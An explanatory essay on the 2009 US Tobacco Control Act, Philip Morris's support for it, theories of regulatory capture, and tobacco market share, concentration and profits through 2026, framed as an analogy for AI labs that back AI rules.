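# The 2009 US Tobacco Law and AI Rules Backed by AI Labs: Does Incumbent Support Predict Entrenchment?

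## What did the 2009 tobacco law require?

In June 2009 Congress passed the *Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act* (2009), or Tobacco Control Act, which gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) power over how companies make, sell and advertise cigarettes and smokeless tobacco. Public-health groups had wanted such a law for years, and so had Philip Morris, the country's largest cigarette maker, which lobbied for the bill while the other major companies opposed it. *FDA Tobacco Regulation* (2009), a Congressional Research Service briefing written for members of Congress a few weeks before the law passed, reported that those companies feared the new federal powers, including tight limits on marketing, would further consolidate Philip Morris's dominance. This raises the questions of why an industry's leading firm would ask for regulation and whether its rivals were right about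 the result.

An incumbent is a firm already established in a market when a rule takes effect. A barrier to entry is a cost or other obstacle that newcomers face and that incumbents either never faced or have already overcome. Entrenchment is a lasting advantage over present or future rivals that incumbents would not have had without the rule, so a high market share after a law passes does not prove entrenchment if the share was just as high before. Regulatory capture means regulation shaped to serve the regulated firms instead of the public. A rule can raise a barrier to entry without capture, because keeping some products off the market may serve the public.

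Several leading AI developers have asked governments for rules, which raises similar questions. An AI lab is a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some proposed rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of calculation, called a compute threshold and counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) anyone can download and run.

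### From the 1996 rule to the 2009 Act

The FDA first tried to regulate cigarettes without a new law. In August 1996 it issued a rule that classified nicotine as a drug and cigarettes as devices for delivering it, which brought them under the statute the agency already enforced. The rule barred sales to anyone under 18, free samples, and brand-name sponsorship of sporting events. It also limited ads in publications with many young readers to black text on a white background.

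The tobacco companies sued. A federal district court in North Carolina accepted that the FDA had authority over tobacco but threw out the advertising limits. An appeals court then rejected the FDA's authority altogether, and on 21 March 2000 the Supreme Court agreed with the appeals court by five votes to four (Redhead and Burrows, 2008, *FDA Regulation of Tobacco Products*). The majority reasoned that the existing statute forbade the sale of drugs and devices that the FDA had not found safe and effective. Because the FDA could not find cigarettes safe, it would have to ban them if it had authority over them, yet Congress had passed several laws that plainly assumed they would stay on sale. Any workable tobacco law would therefore need a different test that a lethal product could pass.

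Congress had already failed once to pass a law giving the FDA explicit authority over tobacco. In June 1997, the companies and a group of state attorneys general agreed on a national settlement that would have given the FDA that authority and protected the companies from class-action suits. The companies would have paid $368.5 billion over 25 years. The settlement needed legislation to take effect, but Senator John McCain's bill to implement it raised the cost to $516 billion and offered the companies less legal protection. The industry spent $40 million on advertising against the bill, which died in the Senate in June 1998. That November, the four major companies settled with 46 states by contract in the Master Settlement Agreement, which did not change the FDA's powers.

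Redhead and Burrows count seven bills in 2001 and 2002, after the Supreme Court's ruling, none of which advanced. In 2003 Philip Morris supported a version that public-health groups opposed. After months of negotiation, a new text emerged in May 2004, and both Philip Morris and the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, a leading anti-smoking lobby, declared "enthusiastic" support. The Senate passed it twice that year, once by 78 votes to 15, but House negotiators rejected it. A 2005 version also failed. The sponsors introduced another bill in February 2007, and the House passed it in July 2008 over the objections of the Bush administration, whose FDA commissioner worried that regulation would create a false impression that tobacco was safe. The Senate never voted on it. In April 2009 the House passed a successor, H.R. 1256, by 298 to 112, and President Barack Obama signed the Act on 22 June.

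### The cut-off date and the routes to market

Much of the Act depends on its definition of a "new tobacco product" as one not commercially marketed in the United States on 15 February 2007. Products on ordinary sale that day (test marketing does not count) need no FDA permission unless their makers change them. A change to the design, a component, an ingredient or the nicotine content makes an old product new. The Marlboro of early 2007 could therefore stay on sale indefinitely, but a reformulated version had to go to the FDA.

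The date is the day the sponsors introduced the earlier bill. It appears on the first page of both the U.S. Senate's *S. 625* (2007) and its companion, the U.S. House of Representatives' *H. R. 1108* (2007). H.R. 1256, the bill that became law, kept it. Because the date was already 28 months past at the signing, companies could not rush products to market to beat it, and any they had launched in the meantime were retroactively treated as new.

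Substantial equivalence is the less demanding of the two main routes for a new product. The maker files a report at least 90 days before it plans to start selling. It must show either that the product has the same characteristics (materials, ingredients, design, composition and heating source) as a comparison product, or that the differences do not raise "different questions of public health". The comparison product must have been on the market on the cut-off date or have already been judged equivalent by the FDA. The company "must prove" the resemblance, as the FDA (2011) put it when it published its first guidance. The product cannot go on sale until the FDA issues an order, and Congress set no deadline for that order. A narrow exemption covers minor changes to additives.

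The law's text does not stop a company from comparing a new product with another company's old one. But a company that sold no tobacco in 2007 would have to document a competitor's ingredients and design, and a product unlike anything on sale that year would have no old product to match.

Such a product needs a premarket order. The applicant must submit full reports of every investigation into the product's health risks that it knows of or reasonably should know of, along with a complete list of components, a description of the manufacturing methods, samples and proposed labels. The FDA must refuse the order unless the applicant shows that sale of the product would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health", a test Congress adopted in place of "safe and effective". The test covers the whole population, both smokers and non-smokers, so the agency has to weigh whether the product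 would make existing users more or less likely to quit and non-users more or less likely to start. A product much less harmful than a cigarette could fail if it drew in enough teenagers. The statute calls for well-controlled investigations "when appropriate", possibly including clinical ones, but lets the FDA accept other valid scientific evidence. The agency has 180 days to decide, and a rejected applicant has 30 days to challenge the decision in a federal appeals court.

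Makers could keep selling products launched between the cut-off date and 22 March 2011, 21 months after the signing, if they filed a substantial-equivalence report by the end of that period. This permission lasted unless the FDA ruled that the product was not equivalent. WUNC, a public radio station in North Carolina, reported that R.J. Reynolds, the second-largest cigarette maker, had submitted applications before the deadline. Slow FDA reviews therefore let these products stay on sale longer, but delayed the launch of products that came later.

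A maker needs a modified risk order before it can sell a tobacco product with a claim, explicit or implied, that the product is less harmful than others, or that it contains less of some substance or exposes the user to less of it. This rule covers labels, advertisements and anything else the maker does through the media that would lead consumers to believe such a claim. To get an order, the maker must show that the product, as people actually use it, will significantly reduce harm to individual users and benefit the health of the population as a whole. If proof about disease would take long-term epidemiological studies, the maker can instead seek an order for a weaker claim, that the product reduces exposure to a substance. These orders last at most five years, and the maker must show through consumer testing that buyers will not take the claim to mean "less harmful". Under either kind of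 order, the maker must keep studying the product after launch and report every year. An advisory committee has 60 days to make a recommendation on each application, but the law sets no deadline for the final decision and leaves the FDA to draw up a "reasonable timetable".

The words "light", "mild" and "low" count as claims of this sort, and from June 2010 makers could not use them without an order. Makers could still sell the same cigarettes under other names and call smokeless products "smoke-free".

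A product that needs a premarket order and lacks one is legally "adulterated", and the government can seize it. An ordinary violation of the tobacco provisions carries a penalty of up to $15,000. The maximum penalty for an intentional sale without permission starts at $250,000 and doubles every 30 days if the violation continues after written notice, up to $10 million in a single proceeding.

### Advertising, flavours and product standards

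The law's advertising requirements came mostly from the FDA's 1996 rule, which Congress ordered the agency to reissue nearly word for word. The FDA did so on 19 March 2010, according to Redhead and Garvey (2010), *FDA Final Rule Restricting the Sale and Distribution of Cigarettes*. This revived the limits on sponsorship, free samples and colour advertising, now with statutory backing. The FDA left out the ban on outdoor advertising near schools because the Supreme Court had struck down a similar Massachusetts ban in 2001 on free-speech grounds. According to a later edition of the same Congressional Research Service briefing, several tobacco companies sued in August 2009, arguing that the Act itself violated their right to commercial speech. Congress also required warnings over the top half of the front and back of each cigarette pack, and forbade companies to suggest to customers that the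 FDA had approved or endorsed a tobacco product.

The law banned cigarettes with a characterising flavour such as clove, cherry, chocolate or vanilla, starting three months after it was signed. Congress exempted menthol, but gave a new scientific advisory committee a year to report on it and left the FDA free to act on it later.

The FDA can also set product standards, which may cut nicotine or remove harmful constituents from every cigarette on the market, including those that the cut-off date spared. It may not ban all cigarettes or any other main class of tobacco product, or require nicotine yields of zero. New products and new standards must both be "appropriate for the protection of the public health", but a company has to make that case before selling a new product, while the FDA has to make it before restricting an existing one. The FDA must also give public notice and allow at least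 60 days for comments, and a new standard normally cannot take effect for a year after that. Its recall power also favors existing products, since it covers only defects "not ordinarily contained in tobacco products on the market", which excludes the ordinary dangers of smoking.

### Fees, small firms and the states

The law requires the tobacco industry to pay for its own regulation. Congress set the total fees in the statute, starting at $85 million for 2009 and rising to $712 million a year from 2019, and barred the FDA from spending any other money on tobacco after a short start-up period. The law divides the total among classes of product, then among companies by their share of each class. A company with half the cigarette market therefore pays about half of the cigarette fees, and the cost per pack is about the same for large and small companies. Applications for new products, by contrast,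 cost small sellers more per pack, because the supporting studies cost roughly the same whether a company expects to sell a million packs or a billion.

Congress made allowances for small manufacturers, defined as those with fewer than 350 employees. They got at least four extra years to meet manufacturing standards, a slower timetable for laboratory testing, the right to buy testing jointly, and an FDA office to help them comply. These allowances do not extend to the cut-off date, the substantial-equivalence report or the premarket application, so a firm of 50 people has to meet the same burden of proof as Philip Morris.

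The Act preempts (overrides) state requirements on product standards, premarket review, labelling, manufacturing practice and modified risk claims wherever they differ from the federal ones or add to them. States may still go further than federal law on sales, taxes, minimum ages and indoor smoking. They may also limit the time, place and manner of cigarette advertising, but not its content. The Act left state product-liability law intact, so the companies did not get the protection from lawsuits that the 1997 settlement had offered them. In a separate clause, Congress declared that nothing in the Act should "establish a precedent with regard to any other industry". That clause governs how courts read the statute and does not prevent comparing the Act with rules for other industries.

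### The cigarette companies in 2009

Philip Morris USA, a subsidiary of the holding company Altria, had over 50% of retail cigarette sales, according to Altria's *2008 Annual Report* (2009). Altria had also bought the U.S. Smokeless Tobacco Company and the cigar maker John Middleton. R.J. Reynolds was second, with about 28%. Its parent, Reynolds American (2010), said it also owned the second-largest smokeless tobacco company. Reynolds American was formed by a merger of the second- and third-largest cigarette firms. The FTC (2004), the federal competition agency, had judged the merger unlikely to harm consumers, even though Reynolds had recently lost a fifth of its share. R.J. Reynolds reported another fall in share for 2008, when it also dropped a number of low-margin brands. Lorillard, the maker of the menthol brand Newport, was third. Next were the makers of discount cigarettes, including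 Commonwealth Brands, which the FTC had counted as one of five major manufacturers in its annual cigarette report.

All of these firms, including the discount makers, were incumbents on 15 February 2007, so the cut-off date spared their existing brands along with Marlboro. It separated firms with products on the market that day from firms with none, and gave Philip Morris no legal privilege over Reynolds or Lorillard. Philip Morris's competitors said in 2009 that they feared the Act's limits on marketing, which might protect a market leader by making it harder for smaller brands to win its customers. The Act could in principle have entrenched the established industry against newcomers, or one company against the rest of the industry, and evidence for one would not settle whether the other had happened.

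## Why did Philip Morris support it?

In February 2000, a month before the Supreme Court ruled in the tobacco companies' favour, Philip Morris told the press that it was open to "some" government regulation of cigarettes. It then lobbied for an FDA bill until one passed. The company, its rivals and outside researchers have variously explained the change as an attempt to repair its reputation, protect itself in lawsuits, get predictable national rules, sell less harmful products or gain on competitors. The company could have had several of these motives at once, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

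In 1995, Philip Morris staff wrote that some legal restriction was inevitable and that "it's better to shape the agenda than to stand pat and fight", according to PR Watch's *The Untold Story of How & Why Philip Morris is Pushing*, an article critical of the bill. In a 1998 paper, company lawyer Mark Berlind warned that FDA authority over tobacco under the existing statute "could ultimately lead to a new Prohibition", a difficulty the Supreme Court would also raise in 2000. According to a summary by Anne Landman, a researcher of tobacco-industry documents who also opposed the bill, he proposed a separate system in which the government would check that manufacturers did not add to the inherent risks of smoking, keep the public informed, and leave adults free to smoke. Like his proposal, the Act ruled out a ban, but it also let the FDA order major design changes, a power for which he had found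 no precedent in the regulation of alcohol, guns or gambling.

In *Thank You for Regulating* (2009), a law-review article on the bill introduced in 2007, Kevin Gauntt Barker reported that executives thought it better to act under a Republican Congress than to risk harsher rules from a Democratic one. So they were comparing the bill with the law they expected to get otherwise. A firm in that position can sensibly back a rule that costs it money, so its support alone does not show that the rule will strengthen the firm.

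Philip Morris lobbied extensively and sometimes covertly. According to Barker, the company publicly criticised two early bills while privately rallying support for them, to avoid seeming to dictate terms to Congress. It also had to win over tobacco farmers, whom it had spent years rallying against the FDA. When the lobbyist John Scruggs visited a Kentucky warehouse in March 2002, several farmers wore "Keep FDA off the Farm!" caps that Philip Morris had given them. According to *Philip Morris Touts FDA Regulation of Cigarettes*, a Convenience Store News summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report, the company gained their support by pairing the FDA bill with a measure they wanted, the end of an old federal subsidy programme.

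### Reputation and lawsuits

Philip Morris's reputation had suffered in the 1990s. The company fell from second on *Fortune* magazine's list of most admired companies in 1990 to 147th in 1997, and Barker cites a *BusinessWeek* estimate that its shares lost $83.2 billion in value over 1998 and 1999. Patricia McDaniel and Ruth Malone, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, searched internal company documents made public by tobacco lawsuits. According to UCSF's *Study shows Philip Morris pursued tobacco regulation to enhance its image*, a summary of their 2005 findings, the company's support for FDA regulation was part of a broad effort to look socially responsible.

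As part of this effort, Philip Morris ran polls that contrasted two extremes, which made it appear that the public backed the company's position. Barker reports from the same documents that disapproval of Philip Morris fell from 50% to 35% when the company told people it favoured federal regulation. Its lobbyists also showed Republicans polls in which suburban swing voters favoured FDA regulation. This support did not come only from loaded questions, since ABC News' *Broad Support for Cigarette Regs* (2007), an independent poll, found 66% in favour of giving the FDA power over cigarettes. Philip Morris's own market research suggested that 63% of the public thought FDA regulation would lead people to believe cigarettes can be safe. Malone took this as a reason to be cautious about any bill the company could accept.

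*What Is Our Story?* (McDaniel and Malone, 2015) traces how Philip Morris explained its new image to its employees. Executives told them that society gives a company permission to operate and can withdraw it, and in 2000 the company acknowledged that smoking causes disease. But when employees suggested that it publicly support a national smoking age of 21, the company apparently rejected the idea, and the bill it backed barred the FDA from raising the age above 18. This is the most direct evidence for any of the motives, because it comes from documents that the company did not expect outsiders to read. It shows that managers expected regulation to improve the company's image, though they could have expected other benefits too.

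The evidence that Philip Morris supported the law to avoid lawsuits is more mixed. The documents list "avoiding litigation" as a business benefit of FDA regulation, and in 2000 the company made federal protection from damages claims under state law a condition of its support. Scruggs told congressional staff that Philip Morris would do everything in its power to kill any bill without that protection. Yet Philip Morris supported the Act, which left state product-liability law unchanged. Either the company had come to value the protection less or it expected enough from the rest of the law to support it without the protection. Critics suspected that it still hoped for indirect protection. PR Watch's *Is Philip Morris Driving the FDA Regulation Train?* interpreted a list of principles that the company drew up in 2000 as a plan to shift liability for the safety of cigarettes to the FDA, but nothing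 in the Act does that.

### Predictable rules and less harmful products

Philip Morris itself usually gave predictability as its reason. Michael Pfeil, the company's head of communications, wrote in *The Time Is Right For Federal Regulation Of Cigarettes* (2001) that regulation would bring "greater predictability to the tobacco business" and define the "rules of the game". He wanted Congress to apply the marketing limits of the 1998 settlement with the states to the whole industry. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2003 that the company wanted predictability most, because legal and competitive uncertainty hurt its share price. Predictability would benefit every established firm, and Berlind defended the bill on that ground in 2004, saying that all "legitimate participants" in the industry would in time see the benefits.

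The company also wanted to sell products that it could call less harmful. Cigarette sales were falling every year, and Philip Morris had built a $350 million research centre, mostly to develop lower-risk products. These would sell only if smokers believed the claims, and few people trusted tobacco companies. Barker cites a Canadian survey in which 79% of adults said that tobacco companies rarely or never told the truth. An FDA decision on the claims would be more credible, and might protect the company from fraud suits like those over "light" cigarettes. Mike Szymanczyk, the chief executive of Philip Morris USA, put harm reduction "first and foremost" in a statement printed in the record of an October 2007 hearing, the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *The Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act* (2008).

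This interest predates the public campaign. In 1999 the FDA asked the Institute of Medicine, a body that advises the US government on health, how to assess tobacco products that might reduce harm. Tan, Kyriss and Glantz (2013) found that Philip Morris had its lawyers and consultants attend the first meeting of the Institute's committee, compile reports on each member and look for ways to gain access to the process. The tobacco companies were pleased with the committee's report, but Tan and colleagues could not establish that the lobbying had changed it.

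The committee recommended that manufacturers obtain approval before claiming that a product reduced risk or exposure. But it would have let them sell new products without such claims after notifying the agency and certifying that the products were no more dangerous than similar cigarettes. Congress adopted the approval requirement for claims but also required FDA permission for any new product. Philip Morris therefore backed a law that made its own new products harder to launch than the committee had proposed. It may have accepted this in exchange for official approval, or welcomed it because its competitors would face the same obstacle, but the evidence doesn't show which.

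### The rivals' objections

After the Senate approved the bill in July 2004, R.J. Reynolds spokesman David Howard called it "the most anti-competitive bill passed by Congress in decades", according to Convenience Store News' *Where There's Smoke, There's Ire*. He argued that it could take away many of the ways Reynolds reached adult smokers. Lorillard said in 2008 that it supported reasonable federal regulation but that this bill would give an advantage to its "larger rivals", including Reynolds and Philip Morris.

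Szymanczyk denied that the bill would favour any company. He pointed out that the 1998 settlement had restricted billboards and other advertising without freezing market shares, and that both old and new brands had since gained ground. The *Wall Street Journal*, however, reported that Philip Morris had fought the states' proposed limits on advertising, and that the limits then protected Marlboro from other brands. On that account, a company can benefit from a rule it opposed. Such cases weaken predictions based on lobbying as much as cases where a rule hurts a company that supported it. The newspaper also reported that some executives wondered whether FDA regulation might solidify the company's dominance.

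By 2003, Philip Morris was losing sales to cheap brands such as Bronco and Roger, made by small firms. Limits on advertising would do little to hurt brands that competed on price. Uniform manufacturing and testing rules could hurt them more, because a small firm spreads the cost over fewer packs.

Barker doubted that advertising explained the split in the industry. The settlement had already removed most advertising outlets, the Constitution's protection of commercial speech limited what restrictions the FDA could add, and less advertising would probably reduce sales of all brands, including Marlboro. He suggested that Philip Morris might have been more confident of coping with regulation after years of planning for it, but concluded that the disagreement "remains a mystery".

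### Three economic theories

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries as a rule acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Governments can help firms by granting subsidies, controlling entry, restricting substitutes and fixing prices. A small number of firms with much at stake also organise more easily than millions of customers who each lose a little. Barker applied this theory to tobacco by comparing the industry with the railroads, whose executives supported federal regulation in the 1880s partly to end price wars. But the leading railroads were nearly unanimous in their support, while only one major tobacco company supported the 2009 law. Stigler's theory is better at explaining why an industry might want regulation than why most of an industry would fight it.

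Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) that a single dominant firm can profit from a measure that raises its own costs if the measure raises its competitors' costs by more. The competitors raise their prices to cover the increase, which lets the dominant firm raise its prices too. It gains if the market price rises by more than its own cost per unit does. It does not have to drive anyone out of business or lose money first, as it would in a price war.

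This example uses round numbers, not estimates of the Act's cost, to show how large the effect could be. Suppose a rule costs every cigarette firm $40 million a year regardless of size. That is half a cent a pack for a firm selling 8 billion packs a year and 10 cents a pack for a firm selling 400 million. If the small firm raises its price by 10 cents to cover the cost, and the large firm matches the increase without losing sales, the large firm takes in an extra $800 million a year, or $760 million after its own compliance cost. Under these assumptions, the gain equals the compliance cost times one less than the ratio of the large firm's sales to the small firm's, which here is $40 million times 19.

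The result depends on several assumptions, and some matter much more than others:

- **Sales hold.** This one is fairly safe for cigarettes. If a pack costs $5, the large firm earns 50 cents on each, and the increase cuts its sales by 0.8%, its gain is still about $722 million.
- **The small firm's cost sets the price.** If the price depends instead on a rival selling 4 billion packs, it rises by only 1 cent and the large firm gains $40 million. Reynolds had a little over half of Philip Morris's sales, so this is closer to the contest between those two.
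- **The small firm passes the cost on.** A fixed cost does not rise with each extra pack, so the small firm may keep its old price to protect its sales. The large firm then loses $40 million, unless the small firm eventually closes and its customers switch.
- **Each firm pays once.** If the rule charges $40 million per product and the large firm sells 20 products to the small firm's one, both pay 10 cents a pack and the gain disappears.

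A newcomer in the example would need to charge 10 cents more to break even, so all the incumbents could raise prices by up to 10 cents without attracting one. The Act does not fit the example neatly, because its user fees depend on market share and its application costs apply only to new products.

The economist Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), on the politics of such rules, takes its name from laws that closed liquor stores on Sundays in the American South. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers profited from a day without legal competition. The Baptists made the laws respectable, and politicians could please both groups at once. Philip Morris needed the health groups in the same way, since its earlier bills had failed without them. But unlike Yandle's two groups, which never had to meet, Philip Morris and the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids negotiated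 over the bill's text.

### The split among health groups

Those talks divided the anti-smoking movement. PR Watch, citing the newspaper *Roll Call* and the political scientist Michael Givel, reported that the talks began in November 2001 and that the Campaign did not tell even its closest allies. One of Philip Morris's plans in the mid-1990s was to approach moderate groups to disrupt the movement's cohesion and "enhance internal conflicts".

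Alan Blum, a doctor who directed a tobacco research centre at the University of Alabama, said Congress could rename the 2007 bill the "Marlboro Protection Act". Michael Siegel of Boston University objected that companies would market products with "reduced exposure" to some substance as if they were safer. After the Act passed, Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks (2009), in *Compromise or Capitulation?*, argued that earlier compromises with the industry had brought short-term gains but held back long-term progress, and that companies could now use their "FDA regulated" status to repair their image.

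Barker's main concern was the FDA, which he considered underfunded and already unable to meet its duties. The bill required the agency to consider specific matters before setting a product standard, including the effect on current smokers and the demand for contraband. Barker thought each would give Philip Morris an argument in court. If the FDA halved the nicotine in cigarettes, for example, the company could claim that smokers would smoke more or buy on the black market. Even unsuccessful suits could deter the agency from trying again. He also feared that the FDA would share responsibility for any increase in smoking that followed its approval of a "reduced-risk" cigarette. He was predicting the bill's effects, so only the later record can show whether the delay and litigation occurred.

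Matthew Myers, president of the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, replied for the supporters in *FDA legislation* (2007), published in the journal *Tobacco Control*. He wrote that the 63 major national health organisations backing the bill had been consistent, while Philip Morris had changed its position. The health groups had opposed the company's preferred bills in 2001, he said, and the new bill no longer contained their loopholes. The new bill also made it easier for the FDA to set product standards and barred companies from advertising their products as "FDA approved". He pointed to the opposition of every other tobacco company as a sign that most of the industry thought the bill was bad for business.

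That last argument is weak, because rivals would also oppose a bill that harmed only them. His claim that Philip Morris made concessions is easier to check. In 2001 Pfeil wanted the FDA to ensure "consistent use" of words such as "light", but the Act banned them unless the FDA approved the claim. He also asked for the marketing limits of the 1998 settlement, but Congress revived the FDA's stricter 1996 rule. In 2007 Szymanczyk endorsed warnings covering 30% of the front and back of a pack, but the final law required 50%.

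These concessions concerned the sale of existing cigarettes, and the two largest companies were arguing over Marlboro's position among those brands. Szymanczyk's statement went through the bill section by section without discussing the permission that new products would need, the rule that would most burden firms not yet in the market. Howard, whose 2004 complaint was about advertising, did not raise it either.

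## Did the law protect the market leader's share?

Philip Morris has a smaller share of the American cigarette market today than it had when Congress passed the Act, but it makes much more money there. The company had a little over half of retail sales in 2008 and, according to Altria's *2009 Annual Report* (2010), half in 2009. By the second quarter of 2026 its share was 45.5% (Altria, 2026). But Altria earned more from cigarettes and cigars in the first six months of 2026 than in all of 2009.

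R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard had warned that the law would help larger rivals at their expense. Market share alone is not enough to determine whether they were right. Market concentration, the degree to which a few firms dominate an industry, can rise while the leader's share falls, for instance when two of its rivals merge. A firm that is losing share can also gain pricing power, the ability to raise prices without losing so many sales that profit falls.

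### Philip Morris and Marlboro

| Period | Philip Morris USA, share of US retail cigarette sales | Marlboro | Its other brands | Altria's operating income from cigarettes and cigars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, full year | about 50% | 41.8% | about 8% | $5.2 billion |
| First half of 2025 | 45.1% | 41.0% | 4.1% | $5.4 billion |
| First half of 2026 | 45.5% | 39.6% | 5.9% | $5.6 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | about 45.7% | 39.5% | about 6.2% | $3.1 billion (adjusted) |

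The Marlboro figure for the latest quarter comes from 24/7 Wall St.'s *Altria Q3 2026* (2026). The company's total market share for that quarter is its second-quarter share plus the 0.2-point gain reported in AlphaSense's results summary, *Altria Group Inc Earnings*. Philip Morris's share was 50.9% late in 2008 and 49.4% late in 2009, according to press reports, which is consistent with the rounder figures in its annual reports.

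From 2009 to early 2025 the company lost about five points of share, but Marlboro lost less than one. The rest of the loss came from the company's other brands, which lost about half of their share. Marlboro's stability could support critics who called the bill the "Marlboro Protection Act", but it might have held its share without the law, because it was already the dominant brand and smokers tend to be loyal to their brand. After early 2025, Marlboro lost 1.4 points in a single year.

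The figures are not perfectly comparable over time. Altria's current numbers come from two services that track store sales and wholesale shipments but miss internet and mail-order sales and some tax-advantaged outlets. Cheap brands probably sell better through those channels, so the published figures may overstate Philip Morris's share. The services also sometimes revise their panels of stores, which can change past results. Still, a revision would have to be very large to produce a fall of more than four points.

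Philip Morris's cigarette sales have fallen mainly because Americans smoke less. The company shipped 29.4 billion cigarettes in the first half of 2026. Its share was 45.5%, which implies a market of about 130 billion for the full year, against roughly 300 billion in 2009. At that rate, its annual sales have fallen from about 150 billion cigarettes to 59 billion. If it had kept half of the market, it would now be selling about 65 billion a year, so its smaller share accounts for only 6 billion of the 91 billion lost sales.

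### The growth of cheap cigarettes

Marlboro's recent losses come from smokers trading down to cheaper brands. In the second quarter of 2026, discount brands from all makers had 33.8% of the market, up 2.6 points in a year. Marlboro's share of the remaining premium market was 59.6%, the same as a year earlier, so there was no net shift between Marlboro and the rival premium brands that the Act's marketing limits were supposed to handicap. A brand with 59.6% of the premium segment loses about 1.5 points of the whole market when that segment shrinks by 2.6 points, which matches Marlboro's loss.

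Philip Morris responded by selling more cheap cigarettes itself. Its discount shipments rose by 67% in a year, mostly because of Basic, while shipments of Marlboro, its main brand, fell by 7.4%. The discount growth raised its total share slightly. Philip Morris could expand Basic without the FDA order that a new discount brand would need, because Basic predates the law's cut-off date.

Small manufacturers with their own brands have also done well. Altria's *Q2 2026 Earnings* (2026), a sheet of figures for investors, shows that the three largest manufacturers' discount brands have 17.8% of the whole cigarette market and all other makers' discount brands have 16.0%. The three are Philip Morris, Reynolds and ITG Brands, the American arm of Imperial, the British company that had owned Commonwealth Brands. In 2008 all firms other than Philip Morris and Reynolds had about 22% of the market, and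 Lorillard alone had roughly a tenth, so the smaller makers, including Commonwealth, had at most about 12%. The smaller makers now have at least 16%, not counting Commonwealth.

This group gained, even though its members have the fewest packs over which to spread the cost of compliance. It should have suffered most if the law had entrenched Philip Morris against firms already selling cigarettes. One possible reason for the gain is that small firms that did not change their cigarettes avoided the cost of applications. The figures cannot show whether the Act kept out new firms, because they include only firms that sold cigarettes.

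### Concentration

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 100 squared, or 10,000, and a market of 100 equal firms scores 100. Squaring gives large firms far more weight than small ones. The US competition agencies' 2023 merger guidelines treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

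The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by adding the squares of firms' market shares. In 2008, Philip Morris's 50% share contributed 2,500 points, Reynolds's 28% contributed 784, and Lorillard's share of about 10% contributed about 100. If a dozen firms with 1% each held the remaining 12%, they would have added only 12 points, for a total of about 3,400.

By mid-2026, Philip Morris's contribution to the index had fallen to 2,070. Small makers' discount brands had 16% of the market, which leaves 38.5% for Reynolds and ITG, minus any premium cigarettes that small firms sell. If Reynolds had 30% and ITG 8.5%, they would add 900 and 72. Small makers would add perhaps 16, bringing the total to about 3,060. The split between Reynolds and ITG is an assumption, but Reynolds would need about 36% of the market to bring the index back to 3,400. So concentration has probably fallen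 a little since 2008, though it remains far above the guidelines' threshold.

This is a modest change for an industry whose second- and third-largest firms merged in 2015, when Reynolds bought Lorillard to get Newport, the leading menthol brand. A merger raises the index by twice the product of the two firms' shares, so combining shares of 28% and 10% would have added 560 points. The increase was smaller because Reynolds sold several brands, including Winston, Kool and Salem, to Imperial as part of the deal. The decline of Philip Morris and the growth of small makers have since offset the rest of the increase.

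### Prices and profits

The best evidence of pricing power is that Altria's profits rose while the number of packs it sold fell sharply. Its operating income from cigarettes and cigars was $5.2 billion in 2009 and $5.6 billion in the first half of 2026 alone. Consumer prices rose by roughly half in those years, so annual profit has increased by something like 40% after inflation. The company made around 70 cents a pack in 2009, on about 7.5 billion packs. In the first half of 2026 it made about $3.80 a pack, including a small amount of profit from cigars.

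Marlboro cost an average of $10.15 a pack in the second quarter of 2026, 60 cents more than a year before. State taxes rose by an average of 9 cents over the same period, so most of the increase went to manufacturers, wholesalers and shops. The Act's fees cannot explain the increase either. They total $712 million a year, which would be about 11 cents a pack if they all fell on the 6.5 billion packs of cigarettes now sold each year.

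Altria estimates that the price elasticity of demand for cigarettes is −0.35, meaning that a 10% price increase cuts the number sold by 3.5%. In the year to June 2026, it attributed 1.9 percentage points of the industry's decline to higher prices, which implies a price increase of about 5.4%. Selling 1.9% fewer cigarettes at prices 5.4% higher raises revenue by about 3.4%, and the companies also spend less on making cigarettes.

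An elasticity that low also shows that the companies do not fully control prices. A monopolist facing such demand would keep raising the price until customers became more sensitive to it. Cigarette makers stop earlier, partly because smokers can switch to discount brands, including those of the small makers, which limits the market leader's pricing power. A higher price today may also lead more people to quit over the following years, an effect that a short-run elasticity would miss.

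Altria's profits were growing before the Act could have had much effect. Its income from cigarettes rose by $189 million in 2009. That year it also cut costs by $398 million across all its businesses, partly by closing a factory in North Carolina, and those savings alone could explain the increase.

### Other causes

Neither the falling share nor the rising profit shows whether the law entrenched Philip Morris. Without the law, the share might have fallen further and the profit might have risen anyway, and several other things happened in the same period.

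The federal tax on a pack of cigarettes rose from 39 cents to $1.01 on 1 April 2009, less than three months before President Obama signed the Act. Altria blamed tax increases for lower sales that year and said competitors' discounts after the federal increase had disrupted prices. Any comparison of 2008 with 2010 mixes the effects of the tax and the law.

The flat tax could have raised or lowered Marlboro's share. It shrank the percentage price gap between premium and cheap brands, which should help premium ones. If a premium pack costs $5 and a cheap one $4, the premium pack costs 25% more. After both rise by 62 cents, it costs only 22% more. But higher prices also make smokers with little money look harder for savings, and Altria's complaint about discounting suggests that competitors expected this.

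The 1998 settlement between the companies and the states had already changed the industry in ways that resemble what people feared from the Act. It restricted advertising and required annual payments tied to the number of cigarettes sold, which companies could pass on to smokers much like a tax. To keep other firms from undercutting the companies that signed, states required non-signers to put money into escrow for each cigarette they sold, so these firms faced a special cost a decade before the FDA had any power over tobacco. Altria was still recording a small adjustment from old disputes with the states over the settlement payments in the first half of 2026.

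*Public Policy and Market Competition* (2010), by Federico Ciliberto and Nicolai Kuminoff, studies the price rises that followed the settlement. They estimated how smokers choose between brands, allowing for addiction, and then predicted the prices that different degrees of competition would produce. Under some strong assumptions, including that the firms could foresee the future perfectly, they could not reject the hypothesis that the companies were coordinating their prices over time. This does not prove collusion, but it suggests that the industry had considerable pricing power long before 2009. High prices in 2026 are at least partly a continuation of that earlier pricing power.

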